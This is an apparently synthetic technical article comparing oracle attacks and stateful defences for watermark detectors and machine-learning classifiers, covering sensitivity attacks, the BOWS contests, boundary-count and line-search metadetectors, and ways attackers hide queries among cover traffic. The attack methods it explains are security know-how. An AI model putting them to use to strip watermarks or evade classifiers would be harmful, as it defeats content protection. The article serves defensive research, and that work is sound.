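# Stateful defences against query attacks: from watermark detectors to machine-learning classifiers

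## Repeated queries against watermark detectors and classifiers

A stateful defence protects a program that answers queries by keeping a record of earlier queries and using it when reacting to the next one. A watermark detector takes an image, a sound recording or a video and reports only whether it contains a hidden pattern. A machine-learning classifier takes an input, such as an email or a photograph, and reports only a label, such as "spam" or "cat". Someone who can send either program unlimited queries can use the answers alone to find the boundary between one answer and another, and can then build an input that falls just on the wrong side of it.

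Watermarking researchers met this problem in the 1990s. One example they used was the DVD copyright system, in which a player checks for a watermark before it plays a film, so anyone who owns a player has a detector to experiment on. Watermarking researchers first tried to make the detector's answers harder to exploit, and later built detectors that watch the sequence of queries. Researchers in machine-learning security also took up much the same problem. In *Forgotten Siblings* (2018), Quiring, Arp and Rieck formally described the correspondence between the two fields and found that they had developed similar attacks and defences without noticing each other's work.

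### A hidden pattern and a learned rule

An image of N pixels is a list of N brightness values, and so it is also a point in a space of N dimensions. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, an earlier version of the same work, describe the simplest watermarking scheme. It adds a secret random pattern w to the original image x, pixel by pixel:

x̃ = x + w

To check an image y, the detector multiplies each pixel by the matching entry of w and adds up the products. It reports a watermark if this sum, the correlation yᵀw, exceeds a threshold η.

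Some invented numbers show why this works. Take a grey-scale image of 512 × 512 pixels, so that N = 262,144, and let every entry of w be plus or minus one grey level, which nobody will see. The pattern's correlation with itself is then 262,144. The original image also correlates with the pattern, by accident. If its pixels vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, this accidental part has a standard deviation of 50 × 512 = 25,600. A threshold halfway, at 131,072, lies about five standard deviations from both the typical marked and the typical unmarked image, and the detector will almost never err. (Neighbouring pixels in real photographs resemble each other, so real figures are less tidy.)

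The images whose correlation equals η form a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the space into a marked and an unmarked part. This decision boundary is perpendicular to w, so anyone who learns its orientation has learned the pattern, except for its strength. In the example, subtracting half of w from a typical marked image brings it to the boundary and changes each pixel by half a grey level. The watermark's safety depends on attackers not knowing w, because someone who subtracts a random pattern of plus and minus signs instead would typically need to change each pixel by about 256 grey levels, the whole range from black to white.

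A classifier also divides a space in two. Its designer describes each input as a vector of features, collects labelled examples and fits a decision function f that separates them. For a linear classifier the boundary is again a hyperplane, and the learned weights correspond to w. A decision tree divides the space into boxes, and a neural network has a curved boundary. With more than two classes there are several boundaries, but an attacker who wants a particular wrong label needs to cross only one.

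A classifier's boundary must fit data that its designer does not control, but a watermark's designer has some freedom in placing the detector's boundary, as long as marked images are still detected after compression or noise.

### Two pairs of attacks

Quiring and colleagues define a decision function f for the classifier and g for the watermark detector, each of which takes a vector and returns −1 or +1. In this shared form, two attacks on classifiers correspond to two attacks on watermarks.

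| | Classifier | Watermark detector |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner keeps secret | the model's parameters | the pattern w |
| Crossing the boundary | find the t with the smallest d(t) such that f(x + t) = y* | find the t with the smallest d(t) such that g(x̃ + t) = y⁻ |
| Result | an adversarial example | an image with no detectable watermark |
| Copying the boundary | find f̂ such that the average of d(f(x), f̂(x)) goes to 0 | find ĝ such that the average of d(g(x), ĝ(x)) goes to 0 |
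| Result | model extraction | watermark estimation |

In the attacks that cross the boundary, t is the change to the input and d(t) measures its size, for instance as the sum of the squared pixel changes. The label y* is the wrong answer that the attacker wants, and y⁻ is the answer "no watermark". Apart from the notation, the two problems are the same. In the copying attacks, d is 0 where the original and the copy agree and 1 where they differ, so its average over many inputs is the share of inputs on which the copy is wrong. A good copy of a classifier works on any input, and its holder can study it at leisure to prepare adversarial examples. With a good estimate of a watermark, the attacker can remove the watermark cleanly, or forge it by adding the pattern to images that never carried it.

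The parallel between watermark detectors and classifiers extends beyond notation to the attacks on them. In 2005 Lowd and Meek showed how to recover a linear classifier by searching for the boundary along each feature direction, because the distance to the boundary reveals the feature's weight. Two years later El Choubassi and Moulin published a method of estimating watermarks that Quiring and colleagues describe as very similar.

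The equations fit any program that thresholds a function of a vector, so they support only limited conclusions. They guarantee that an attack which uses only the target's answers can be run against either a watermark detector or a classifier, though it may not succeed. They guarantee much less about a defence that uses the query history, because such a defence must distinguish attackers from honest users, which the equations do not model. Quiring and colleagues also list limits to the parallel. A watermarking defence that draws an entirely new boundary may be useless for a classifier, whose boundary has to fit the data. Knowing part of a classifier's training data is not enough to defeat it, whereas having the original image or the watermark pattern is enough to defeat a watermark.

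### Twenty halvings

Most of these attacks begin by finding a point on the boundary, usually by bisection. Suppose an attacker has a marked image A and an unmarked image B. The blends (1 − λ)A + λB form a straight line from A, at λ = 0, to B, at λ = 1. The detector's output changes somewhere along this line, say at λ = 0.3, but the attacker does not know where.

The attacker submits the midpoint, 0.5, and the detector finds no watermark, so the decision boundary lies between 0 and 0.5. The next query is 0.25, and the detector finds the watermark. The attacker then tries 0.375 (no), 0.3125 (no), 0.28125 (yes) and 0.296875 (yes). Each answer halves the interval that must contain the boundary. After 20 answers, the interval is about a millionth of its original length (1/2²⁰).

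Anyone who reads the list of these 20 queries will notice three things about it:

- The queries crowd the boundary. From the tenth onwards, each lies within a thousandth of the original distance from it.
- They all lie on one straight line between two images.
- They resemble each other more and more. If A and B differ by 60 grey levels at the average pixel of a 512 × 512 image, the last two queries, rounded to whole grey levels, differ by a single level in about 15 of 262,144 pixels.

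Each trace has led to a family of stateful defences. A closeness-to-the-boundary test counts the queries that fall near the boundary, a line-search test looks for queries on a common line, and a similarity test looks for queries nearly identical to earlier ones. The line-search and similarity tests need only the queries themselves, but the closeness-to-the-boundary test also needs some measure of each query's distance from the boundary. For the correlation detector, this distance is |yᵀw − η| divided by the length of w, but there is no such formula for a neural network.

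Boundary counts and line-search tests also differ in what they assume about the attacker. *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks* (Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, 2017) points out that a boundary count assumes only that the attacker must at some stage come close to the boundary. A line-search test assumes a particular search method, which makes it more powerful but limits it to fewer attacks in principle. The paper adds that virtually all oracle attacks, its term for attacks by repeated queries to a detector, search along lines.

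Some attacks on machine-learning classifiers are exceptions. An attacker can scatter queries over the feature space, record the answers and train a substitute model on them. These queries need not lie on a line, be near the decision boundary or resemble one another.

### From the sensitivity attack to BOWS-2

The sensitivity attack, the best-known oracle attack, goes back to a 1997 paper by Cox and Linnartz. It starts from an image near the detector's decision boundary and changes one component at a time to see whether the output changes. This reveals which components matter to the detector, and together they give the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which for a correlation detector is the watermark.

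This first version suited flat boundaries. Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González (2005), in *The Return of the Sensitivity Attack*, introduced a more general method that needs no knowledge of the detection function, only its yes-or-no output. They published it in 2006 as the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack. It treats removal as the minimisation problem in the table above. Whatever direction the attacker tries, a bisection scales the change until the image sits on the boundary, where the detector's answer flips. The attack alters one component slightly, returns to the boundary by bisection, records how much larger or smaller the total change has become, and repeats this for each component. After a full round, it has an estimate of the slope and moves to a boundary point closer to the original image.

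One round is enough if the boundary is flat, but the attacker repeats the procedure if it is curved. Repeating it is guaranteed to find the best solution only if the boundary is convex, although the attack has also worked against polynomial and fractal boundaries.

These attacks need many queries because each one reveals so little. An image of 128 × 128 pixels has 16,384 components, so at 20 queries per bisection a single round takes about 330,000 queries, nearly all of them close to the boundary. A defence that keeps a history of queries can exploit this.

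Public contests tested the threat. *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System* (Comesaña and Pérez-González, 2007) describes the first "Break Our Watermarking System" (BOWS) contest, in which participants had from 15 December 2005 to 15 June 2006 to remove the watermark from three 512 × 512-pixel images while damaging them as little as possible. *Design and Analysis of the First BOWS Contest* (Piva and Barni, 2007) reports that the sensitivity attack was the most successful, and that several entrants modified it to cope with limited time and a limited connection to the detector.

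The second contest, BOWS-2, opened with a limit of 30 detector calls a day for each internet address. The organisers lifted it in the second episode to let sensitivity attacks proceed, as Westfeld (2009) explains in *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2*. Westfeld also notes that each trial can reveal at most one bit about the watermark. At 30 bits a day, filling in the 262,144 unknown signs of the invented pattern above would take about 24 years. Such a quota is already stateful in a limited sense, since it counts queries, but it does not examine their content. A person with access to several addresses can also exceed it.

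### Defences that judge each query alone

Before detectors kept a history of queries, designers tried to make the boundary less informative. One approach was to add randomness, either by giving random answers near the boundary or by computing several verdicts from random subsets of the pixels and reporting, for example, their median. Some of the answers used in a bisection are then wrong, which misleads the search.

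An attacker can counter a randomised boundary by repeating queries. Near the boundary, the probability that the detector returns "yes" changes gradually with position, and 100 repetitions of a query estimate this probability to within about five percentage points. El Choubassi and Moulin showed in 2009 that the attacker can pick some probability p and treat the surface on which "yes" has that probability as a substitute boundary. The search continues there, but each step takes more queries.

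In 2002, Mansour and Tewfik proposed a different obstacle. They replaced the smooth boundary with a fractal one that follows the same course, so that no finite number of points determines its shape. An attacker does not need the exact shape, however, because the fractal stays within a band, and following the band's outer edge (the envelope) leads to nearly the same place. Tondi and colleagues add that intricate boundaries usually make the detector less accurate and are awkward to implement. They also consider zero-knowledge detectors, which use cryptography to avoid disclosing anything beyond the one-bit answer, and observe that the Blind Newton attack needs only that bit.

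Combining defences worked only somewhat better. *On the combination of randomized thresholds and non-parametric boundaries* (2014) describes a detector with a randomised zone whose outer edges have an irregular, non-parametric shape. Under two attacks, one of them Blind Newton, the detector did better than the irregular boundary alone and about as well as the randomised threshold alone. Unlike the randomised threshold alone, it also blocked attacks on the edges of the zone.

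*Broken Arrows*, the watermarking scheme Furon and Bas (2008) designed for BOWS-2, also had a sculpted and randomised detection region. Its boundary included small indents, called snake traps, meant to catch attackers who explore it by random walks. Attackers removed that watermark too. Quiring and colleagues summarise the field's view that such measures mitigate attacks but don't prevent them, which is why researchers moved on to stateful defences. A measure that makes an attack need ten or a hundred times as many queries is still useful to a defender who can also limit how many are allowed.

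Quiring and colleagues obtained a better result by applying an idea from machine learning to watermarking. Attack images seldom look like anything a normal user would submit; many are noise, or photographs with large areas painted grey. So they added a second component to a simple correlation detector, trained to recognise ordinary variations of the marked image, such as compressed, brightened or denoised copies. The detector answered at random when an image was too far from these. The Blind Newton attack removed the watermark from all 50 test images without this component, but from none when it was used with a well-chosen threshold. At that threshold the false-positive rate, defined here as the share of harmless image variations that the detector treated as implausible, was zero.

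This test used only the standard attack, which starts from implausible images. An attacker who searched for a boundary point among mildly distorted images would be harder to defend against. The 2017 version of the paper also warns that if the region of normality is too tight, an attacker could exploit the edge of that region instead.

Researchers have also adapted tools that examine one query at a time from multimedia forensics, which studies whether an image has been manipulated, and steganalysis, which searches images for hidden messages. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Schöttle, Schlögl et al., 2018) uses one of the earliest steganalysis methods, a filter that predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours. The filter adds half the value of each of the four adjacent pixels and subtracts a quarter of the value of each of the four diagonal ones. The prediction is usually close in an unaltered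 image, but tampering with individual pixels makes it worse. The filter flags the image if the average weighted error exceeds a threshold.

The test used the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The threshold was the highest value among 50,000 untouched training images, and the filter then flagged no untouched image in any test. The adversarial examples came from projected gradient descent, which shifts pixels step by step towards a misclassification within a fixed limit per pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the filter caught 53 per cent of the examples against an ordinary network at a limit of 0.1 and all of them at 0.2. The attack left subtler marks against a network trained on adversarial examples, and the filter caught 5 per cent at 0.3 and 85 per cent at 0.4. Together, the filter and the adversarially trained network never fell below 96 per cent accuracy, because the filter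 caught large changes and the network could withstand small ones.

The attacker in these tests knew the network completely but did not try to deceive the filter. The filter also judges each image separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, so an attacker could submit slightly different versions of an image until one passed.

### Detectors with a memory

In *Are you threatening me?*, Barni, Comesana Alfaro and colleagues (2014) asked whether a watermark detector can detect that it is under attack. They proposed two approaches, one based on very general assumptions about the attacker and the other on the particular path that an attack follows, and reported that a few observations are enough for either. Tondi and colleagues, a group that includes the same researchers, define a smart detector as one that can learn from repeated-query attacks and react to them. A detector that only randomises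 its answers near its boundary is not smart by this definition, because it does not determine whether it is under attack.

The component that does determine this is the metadetector, a second detector that reads the query history and leaves the first one unchanged. Quiring and colleagues give the general formula, in which x_t is the current query, x_{t−1} the one before it, and l the number of earlier queries in the record:

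g_m(x_t) = combine( g(x_t), m(x_t, x_{t−1}, …, x_{t−l}) )

The ordinary detector g uses only the current query, while the metadetector m also uses the last l queries. The combining function returns the true answer g(x_t) unless m raises an alarm. After an alarm it can, for example, return misleading answers or refuse further access. Tondi and colleagues also suggest switching to a more convoluted detection function at that point, so that honest users would not lose accuracy when there is no alarm. With l = 0 the defence is stateless. When the system being protected is a classifier, f replaces g.

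The formula does not specify what m computes, and it assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the record. An online service meets this condition more easily than a player in the attacker's home.

Quiring and colleagues list three stateful defences, all from watermarking: the boundary count, line-search detection, and a scheme that Venturini proposed in 2005 to recognise similar queries by hashing. They wrote that adversarial machine learning had not yet examined the idea, and they tested one transfer, a boundary count for decision trees. They name no stateful defence that began in forensics proper, and neither do Schöttle and colleagues, who urge machine-learning researchers to borrow from forensics and steganalysis. This is possibly because a forensic examiner usually receives a finished image and does not see the attempts that preceded it.

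Tondi and colleagues claim that metadetectors suit any binary decision problem in which such attacks are a threat. The formula does apply that widely, but whether a given metadetector works also depends on how often honest queries come near the boundary, lie on a line or repeat one another. For the additive watermark, a defender can calculate much of this from w and a statistical model of images, whereas the owner of a classifier has to estimate it from data.

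## Counting queries near a watermark detector's boundary

Barni and colleagues proposed two metadetectors in 2014. The more general one, the closeness-to-the-boundary test, raises an alarm when too many recent queries fall close to the watermark detector's decision boundary. An honest user should produce few such queries.

Designers could already plan for an adversary by treating detection as a game and preparing for the attacker's best move. Barni and colleagues objected that such designs usually assume the attacker cannot learn the detector's secrets, although repeated queries reveal them. Tondi and colleagues added in 2017 that a detector built for the worst case performs worse than it could when nobody is attacking. A metadetector avoids this loss of performance because the ordinary detector works unchanged until there is an alarm.

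### From margin to alarm

Quiring and colleagues describe the test as a count of the queries inside a margin around the boundary, with the margin's dimensions derived from the statistics of the decision function. For a correlation detector this takes little extra work. The detector computes the correlation yᵀw of every query anyway, in order to compare it with the threshold η. The metadetector records a hit if

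|yᵀw − η| ≤ δ

where δ is half the width of the margin.

To choose δ, the designer needs to know how the correlation varies among honest queries. In the invented 512 × 512 example, it averaged about 0 for unmarked images and about 262,144 for marked ones, with a standard deviation of 25,600 in both groups. The threshold of 131,072 was 5.12 standard deviations from either average. If the correlations follow a normal distribution, the designer can look up the share of honest queries that fall within any given margin of the threshold. The table compares this share with the hits from a 20-step bisection between typical marked and unmarked images.

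| Half-width δ | Honest queries inside the margin | Hits from the bisection |
|---|---|---|
| 12,800 | 1 in 520,000 | at least 16 |
| 25,600 | 1 in 53,000 | at least 17 |
| 51,200 | 1 in 1,100 | at least 18 |
| 89,000 | 1 in 20 | at least 19 |

The last column follows from the halving. The first query lies within 131,072 of the threshold, the second within 65,536, the third within 32,768, and so on. Even a narrow margin therefore contains nearly all the queries. Making the margin seven times as wide adds three hits from the attacker and multiplies the hits from honest users by about 26,000. In this simplified model, a narrow margin is clearly better.

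The metadetector then adds up the hits over a batch of n queries and raises an alarm if the total K reaches some number T. Tondi and colleagues set the thresholds of their metadetectors by the Neyman-Pearson approach, a standard method in statistics: fix the false-positive rate that is tolerable, then catch as many attacks as possible within that limit. The false-positive rate here is the share of honest batches that the metadetector flags. If each honest query falls in the margin with probability p, independently of the others, this rate is

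P(K ≥ T) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from T to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k queries out of n. The designer takes the smallest T that keeps this sum below the limit.

### What the test takes for granted

The test's only assumption about the attacker is that the search comes close to the boundary, whether by bisection, a random walk or a method not yet published.

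The assumption is hard to avoid for the sensitivity attack, which changes one pixel at a time. In the example, every entry of the pattern is plus or minus one, so changing a pixel by the full 255 grey levels moves the correlation by at most 255. The detector's answer can change only if the image was already within 255 of the threshold, or a hundredth of a standard deviation. An attacker who stayed outside even the narrowest margin in the table would therefore learn nothing from changing single pixels.

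Other attacks can avoid the boundary. Quiring and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the *Broken Arrows* detector, using 40,000 small photographs, half of them watermarked. They then altered 250 marked test images until the network no longer detected the watermark, and the real detector failed to detect it in any of them. An attacker could collect the detector's answers for training by submitting ordinary marked and unmarked photographs, just as an honest user would. Checking the finished images against the real detector may produce some queries near the boundary, but far fewer than a search conducted entirely there.

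The assumptions about honest users are more demanding. In Tondi and colleagues' 2017 model, an honest query is either an unmarked signal, drawn from a normal distribution around zero, or a marked one, drawn from the same distribution around w. The defender knows the variance, and the queries are independent. Tondi and colleagues concede that real images are far from meeting the distributional assumptions.

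Two departures from this model would matter for a boundary count. First, honest users' images may lie near the boundary. In the example, if compression or rescaling halves a marked image's correlation with the watermark, the image falls on the threshold. A designer who calculated p from clean images would greatly underestimate it.

Honest queries may also come in clusters. Someone might submit 20 slightly different copies of one photograph, perhaps to see which file format preserves the watermark. If that photograph lies within the margin, all 20 copies may too, and the binomial formula no longer applies.

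### Twenty queries and an alarm at six hits

A second invented example has less tidy traffic. An honest query falls in the margin with probability 0.05, and an attacking query with probability only 0.5, because the attacker also uses queries to find starting points and to take the early steps of each search. The metadetector examines batches of 20 queries and raises an alarm if at least six fall in the margin.

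An honest batch contains one hit on average, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.03 per cent that it contains six or more. A batch of only attacking queries contains ten hits on average and has a probability of about 98 per cent of reaching six. Twenty queries are therefore enough to separate the two quite well, even though only half of the attacker's queries are near the boundary.

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.03 per cent, a service that receives a million honest queries a day, in 50,000 batches, would raise about 16 false alarms daily. For the user with 20 copies of one photograph, the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent if the copies are either all inside the margin or all outside it, about 150 times the calculated rate.

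Barni and colleagues needed only a few observations to detect an attack with either of their metadetectors, but their abstract gives no error rates, batch sizes or number of test images. Tondi and colleagues repeat one set of figures from the 2014 experiments, in which three queries were enough for detection. Those figures are for the line-search test, so they do not show how few queries a boundary count needs.

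### Honest queries in the same batch

Every batch in the example so far is either wholly honest or wholly malicious, a simplification that Barni and colleagues also made in 2014. An attacker who knows about the metadetector can make an alarm less likely by mixing in cover queries that look like those of an honest user. If ten of the 20 queries are cover queries, the expected number of hits falls from ten to 5.5, and the probability of an alarm drops from 98 to about 49 per cent.

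The defender can recover some of this loss with a longer record. With batches of 40 queries, again half of them attacking, an alarm at nine hits would detect about 85 per cent of the attacks and flag about 0.01 per cent of honest batches. But the attacker would have 20 attacking queries in each batch to learn from, instead of ten. Tondi and colleagues describe this dilemma for their line-search test. The attack may succeed before a large batch is complete, but if batches are small, the attacker can spread the useful queries so thinly that no batch contains many. A running count eases the first problem because the defender can raise the alarm at the sixth or ninth hit without waiting for the batch to finish.

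*On the effectiveness of meta-detection for countering oracle attacks in watermarking* (Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, 2015) evaluates the boundary count on batches that mix honest and attacking queries. According to the abstract, earlier work was limited by its assumption that a batch was either all honest or all attacking, and the paper derives conditions for "powerful testing", in which false alarms and missed attacks both become vanishingly rare as the signal's dimension L grows. L is the number of values in which the detector looks for the watermark, typically thousands or tens of thousands. The abstract reports no error rates from the evaluation.

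The 2017 paper by Tondi and colleagues shows that, for detection to be assured, the number of attacking queries must grow faster than the logarithm of L. This is a modest requirement, because logarithms grow slowly. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, and that of 1,000,000 is about 13.8. A sensitivity attack needs at least one search for each component, so its total number of queries grows at least in proportion to L. If all those queries end up in one record, the attack will easily exceed the required rate.

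The condition concerns growth, so it does not set a cutoff at a particular L, such as ten queries being safe and 15 unsafe. An attacker who stays below the required rate may still be caught, but the defender loses the guarantee.

The condition refers to the number of attacking queries, not their share of the batch, even though cover queries did so much damage in the example. A likely reason is that the example holds the honest probability at 0.05, whereas in the papers' model it shrinks as L grows. With the same watermark strength per pixel, quadrupling the number of pixels moves the threshold from about five standard deviations from honest images to about ten. Cover queries drawn from the honest distribution then add almost no hits, so a few attacking queries stand out however many cover queries surround them. This advantage disappears if honest images cluster near the boundary for other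 reasons, such as compression.

The same analysis applies when one attacker shares the detector with honest users. The metadetector then tests whether the users include an attacker. A positive result does not identify the attacker, and a defender who responds by blocking access to the detector would shut out everyone.

### What patience costs the attacker

An attacker can send many more than one cover query for each attacking query. The next table continues the example, with batches of 20 and an alarm at six hits, for an attacker who wants to make 20 attacking queries in total.

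| Attacking queries per batch | Total queries sent | Chance of an alarm per batch | Chance of at least one alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 40 | 49% | 74% |
| 5 | 80 | 6% | 21% |
| 1 | 400 | 0.1% | 2% |

Sending 20 times as many queries reduces the attacker's risk of an alarm from near certainty to one in 50. Tondi and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between the damage to the final image, the probability of escaping detection, and the time the attack takes. An attacker who sends fewer attacking queries locates the boundary less accurately and must distort the image more. Adding cover queries instead preserves accuracy but takes longer, which can be decisive in audio and video systems that work in real time.

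Twenty attacking queries are enough for only one bisection, and a full round of the Blind Newton attack on a 128 × 128 image takes about 330,000. At one query a second, with no harmless queries to hide the attack, the round takes just under four days. An attacker who limits attacking queries to ten in every thousand to avoid detection has to send 33 million queries in total, which takes about 382 days at the same speed. The boundary count therefore slows the attack by a factor of a hundred even if it never raises an alarm. Whether this is enough depends on how long the watermark has to last and whether the attacker can send queries from several accounts at once.

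The defender can also count over a longer period. With one attacking query in 20, hits make up 7.25 per cent of the traffic in the example instead of 5 per cent. A batch of 20 is far too short to detect this difference, but with a record of about 3,000 queries the defender could detect it at roughly the original error rates. By then the attacker would have made about 150 attacking queries. If the attacker halves the share of attacking queries, the defender needs a record about four times as long, so the attacker gets about twice as many useful answers before the alarm.

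Keeping a long record of queries works as a defence only if the defender knows the honest rate precisely. If some honest users have collections of heavily compressed images and produce hits 8 per cent of the time, a rate of 7.25 per cent is unremarkable however many queries the defender records. The designer of a watermark detector can at least measure how compression and similar processing shift the correlation, and can strengthen the watermark to move marked images away from the boundary. A classifier's owner has no known pattern from which to calculate the margin or the honest rate, so Quiring and colleagues had to estimate separate margins from training data when they built a boundary count for decision trees.

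## Detecting queries that lie on one line

The second metadetector of Barni and colleagues, the line-search test, checks whether queries lie on a straight line, as the blends in a bisection do. Three unrelated photographs almost never lie on one line. In 2017, Tondi and colleagues extended the test to attackers who know about it and hide their blends among cover queries.

### Three queries

Honest queries follow the same normal model as in the analysis of the boundary count, with L independent components of variance σ_X² each. In Tondi and colleagues' model of an attack, the attacker begins with one marked signal, Y₁, and one unmarked signal, Y₂, and then submits noisy mixtures of the two:

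Yᵢ = ψᵢY₁ + (1 − ψᵢ)Y₂ + Nᵢ

The weight ψᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and determines the position on the line. The noise Nᵢ has variance σ_N² and represents rounding errors.

Suppose that the signal variance is 10, the noise variance is 1, and the defender suspects that the third query is the midpoint of the first two. The defender computes the difference

Y₃ − (Y₁ + Y₂)/2

If the three queries come from a bisection, the signals cancel and only the noise remains, with a variance of 1. If they come from honest users, nothing cancels and the variances add up to 10 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 15. (The watermark also contributes a little, which this example ignores.)

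To tell which case applies, the defender averages the squared difference over all L components. With 300 components, this average has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.08 for an aligned triple, and a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of about 1.2 for an honest one. An alarm threshold of 3 is about 24 standard deviations above the mean for aligned triples and ten below the mean for honest ones, so a few hundred components are enough to distinguish them.

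The defender does not know the weight ψ and has to try different values. This adds few false alarms, because the variance of the difference for honest queries is 10 × (1 + ψ² + (1 − ψ)²), which is lowest at ψ = 1/2, so no other weight makes three honest queries look more aligned on average.

Barni and colleagues used a likelihood-ratio test in 2014. It finds the best-fitting honest explanation of the batch by choosing which queries carry the watermark, and the best-fitting attack explanation by choosing the weights. It raises an alarm if the attack explanation fits sufficiently better. For three queries, with L = 20,000 and a signal variance eight to twelve times the noise variance, Tondi and colleagues report a probability of missing an attack near 10⁻⁵⁰, at a false-positive rate near 10⁻²⁰ over honest batches.

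These figures describe events too rare to count in a simulation, so they depend on the far tails of the normal distribution and are only as reliable as the model. Within the model, the attacker has almost no chance of succeeding, because the detector raises the alarm at the third query, when the bisection has produced only one answer beyond those for its two starting points.

### Hiding the line among cover queries

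Tondi and colleagues consider a batch of N queries in any order, where D are cover queries that follow the honest distribution exactly and the other N − D lie on one line. They argue that imitating honest users is a sensible disguise because any other disguise would introduce a new pattern that the defender could learn to recognise.

If the defender knew which queries were on the line, the cover queries would achieve nothing, since the defender could set them aside and apply the original test to the rest. Without this knowledge, the exact likelihood test has to consider every subset of three or more queries and find the best weights for each. This takes more work than

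(N/2)(2ᴺ − 2N)

optimisations of a single variable. At a million per second, a batch of 30 queries would take about four and a half hours. A batch of 50 would take more than 892 years, and Tondi and colleagues regard 50 as very small for practical purposes.

Looking only for triples would take much less computation, since 50 queries contain 19,600 triples and 300 queries contain about 4.5 million. Tondi and colleagues instead chose a method that doesn't search through subsets.

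### One matrix for the whole batch

The shortcut uses the N × N covariance matrix of the queries, computed after the detector subtracts each query's estimated watermark. The entry in row i and column j measures how much queries i and j vary together across their L components, so the diagonal entries are the variances of the individual queries. For honest queries, the diagonal entries are all about σ_X² and the others are near zero.

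A blend is almost a weighted sum of two other queries, and this makes the matrix almost singular. For the triple in the example, with the third query at the midpoint, the theoretical matrix is

| | Y₁ | Y₂ | Y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y₁ | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Y₂ | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Y₃ | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Tondi and colleagues propose using three numbers to detect the near-singularity: the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, its determinant and its sphericity statistic. The smallest eigenvalue is the lowest variance that a weighted combination of the queries can have if the squares of the weights add up to one. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. The sphericity statistic is the logarithm of the determinant minus N times the logarithm of the average eigenvalue, so it is zero if all the eigenvalues are equal and negative otherwise.

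| Statistic | Three honest queries | Aligned triple |
|---|---|---|
| Determinant | 1,000 | 100 |
| Sphericity | 0 | −1.87 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 10 | 0.65 |

The smallest eigenvalue is close to the variance of the subtraction in the earlier example, divided by the sum of its squared weights. That sum is 1.5 for Y₃ − (Y₁ + Y₂)/2, so the two variances become 10 for honest queries and 0.67 for the aligned triple. The best possible weights reduce the 0.67 to 0.65. The defender does not need to know which queries to combine, because the eigenvalue calculation finds the weights.

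All three statistics are quick to compute. For a batch of 80 queries with 100 components each, Tondi and colleagues computed the determinant in about 0.17 milliseconds on a server, the sphericity statistic in 0.21 and the smallest eigenvalue in 1.4.

Cover queries make these statistics noisier. With 297 cover queries, the aligned triple still reduces the theoretical determinant by a factor of ten, which lowers its natural logarithm by 2.3. But the defender must estimate the matrix from L components, and by the approximation that Tondi and colleagues use, the logarithm of the estimated determinant for N queries has a standard deviation of √(−2 ln(1 − N/L)). For three queries of 400 components this is about 0.12, so a drop of 2.3 is easy to detect. For 300 queries it is about 1.67, and at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent of honest batches, the determinant would catch only about one such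 attack in six.

The smallest eigenvalue is more robust. With 300 queries and only 400 components, some combination of honest queries will nearly cancel by chance, and random-matrix theory predicts a smallest eigenvalue near 0.2 instead of 10 for an honest batch. The aligned triple lowers it to about 0.13. The difference is now small but still detectable, because these values vary by less than 0.02 from batch to batch.

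Once the batch contains as many queries as there are components, the estimated matrix is always singular. Its determinant and smallest eigenvalue are then zero even for honest users, and none of the three statistics can be used. For a full 512 × 512 image, this limit is about 262,000 queries. The matrix would then have about 69 billion entries, so the defender is likely to run out of memory before reaching it.

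The matrix also becomes nearly singular when a batch contains two almost identical queries. They cancel when one is subtracted from the other, so a single pair produces a very small eigenvalue. This helps the defender against an attacker who tries to keep fewer than three blends in each batch, because the late queries of a bisection are almost identical. To be safe, such an attacker could send only one of these late queries per batch. With batches of 1,000 queries, the 330,000 queries in one round of the Blind Newton attack on a 128 × 128 image would become 330 million, which would take more than ten years at one query a second.

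The same property also causes false alarms for honest users. In the earlier example, a person who submits 20 slightly different copies of one photograph has a 5 per cent chance of triggering the boundary count, but would almost certainly trigger the smallest-eigenvalue test.

### How many cover queries are too many?

Tondi and colleagues could not calculate error rates for the smallest-eigenvalue test, because they knew of no formula for the distribution of the smallest eigenvalue when some queries depend on others. They instead analysed an idealised "genie-aided" detector, which is given the aligned queries and their weights, and therefore the combinations to examine. No real defender has this information, so the analysis gives a limit on what eigenvalue-based tests might achieve.

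For this detector, both false alarms and missed attacks become vanishingly rare as L grows, provided that

D + 2 < N < exp[ ((L − 1)/4) × (1/SNR − 1)² ]

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is σ_X²/σ_N². The left-hand inequality requires at least three queries on the line. The right-hand one limits the size of the batch, and therefore the number of cover queries.

The limit is exponential because the probability that any one variance causes a false alarm falls exponentially with L. The idealised detector computes N variances and raises an alarm if any falls below a threshold T. In an honest batch each variance should be about σ_X², and the probability that it falls below T by chance is at most about exp[−(L − 1)(T − σ_X²)²/(4σ_X⁴)]. Any of the N variances can cause a false alarm, so N has to grow exponentially with L before false alarms become likely. T must be above σ_N² to catch attacks,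 and lowering T towards σ_N² gives the bound.

With L = 400 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, the right-hand side of the bound is about 10³⁵. An attacker could never send enough cover queries to reach it, but the practical tests fail at 400 queries. The bound describes what happens as L grows, so it does not guarantee any particular error rate at L = 400.

Tondi and colleagues proved a weaker result for the determinant. If the batch grows in proportion to L, detection is assured as long as the number of aligned queries also grows without limit, however slowly. Both conditions are easier to meet than the one for the boundary count, which requires the number of attacking queries to grow faster than logarithmically.

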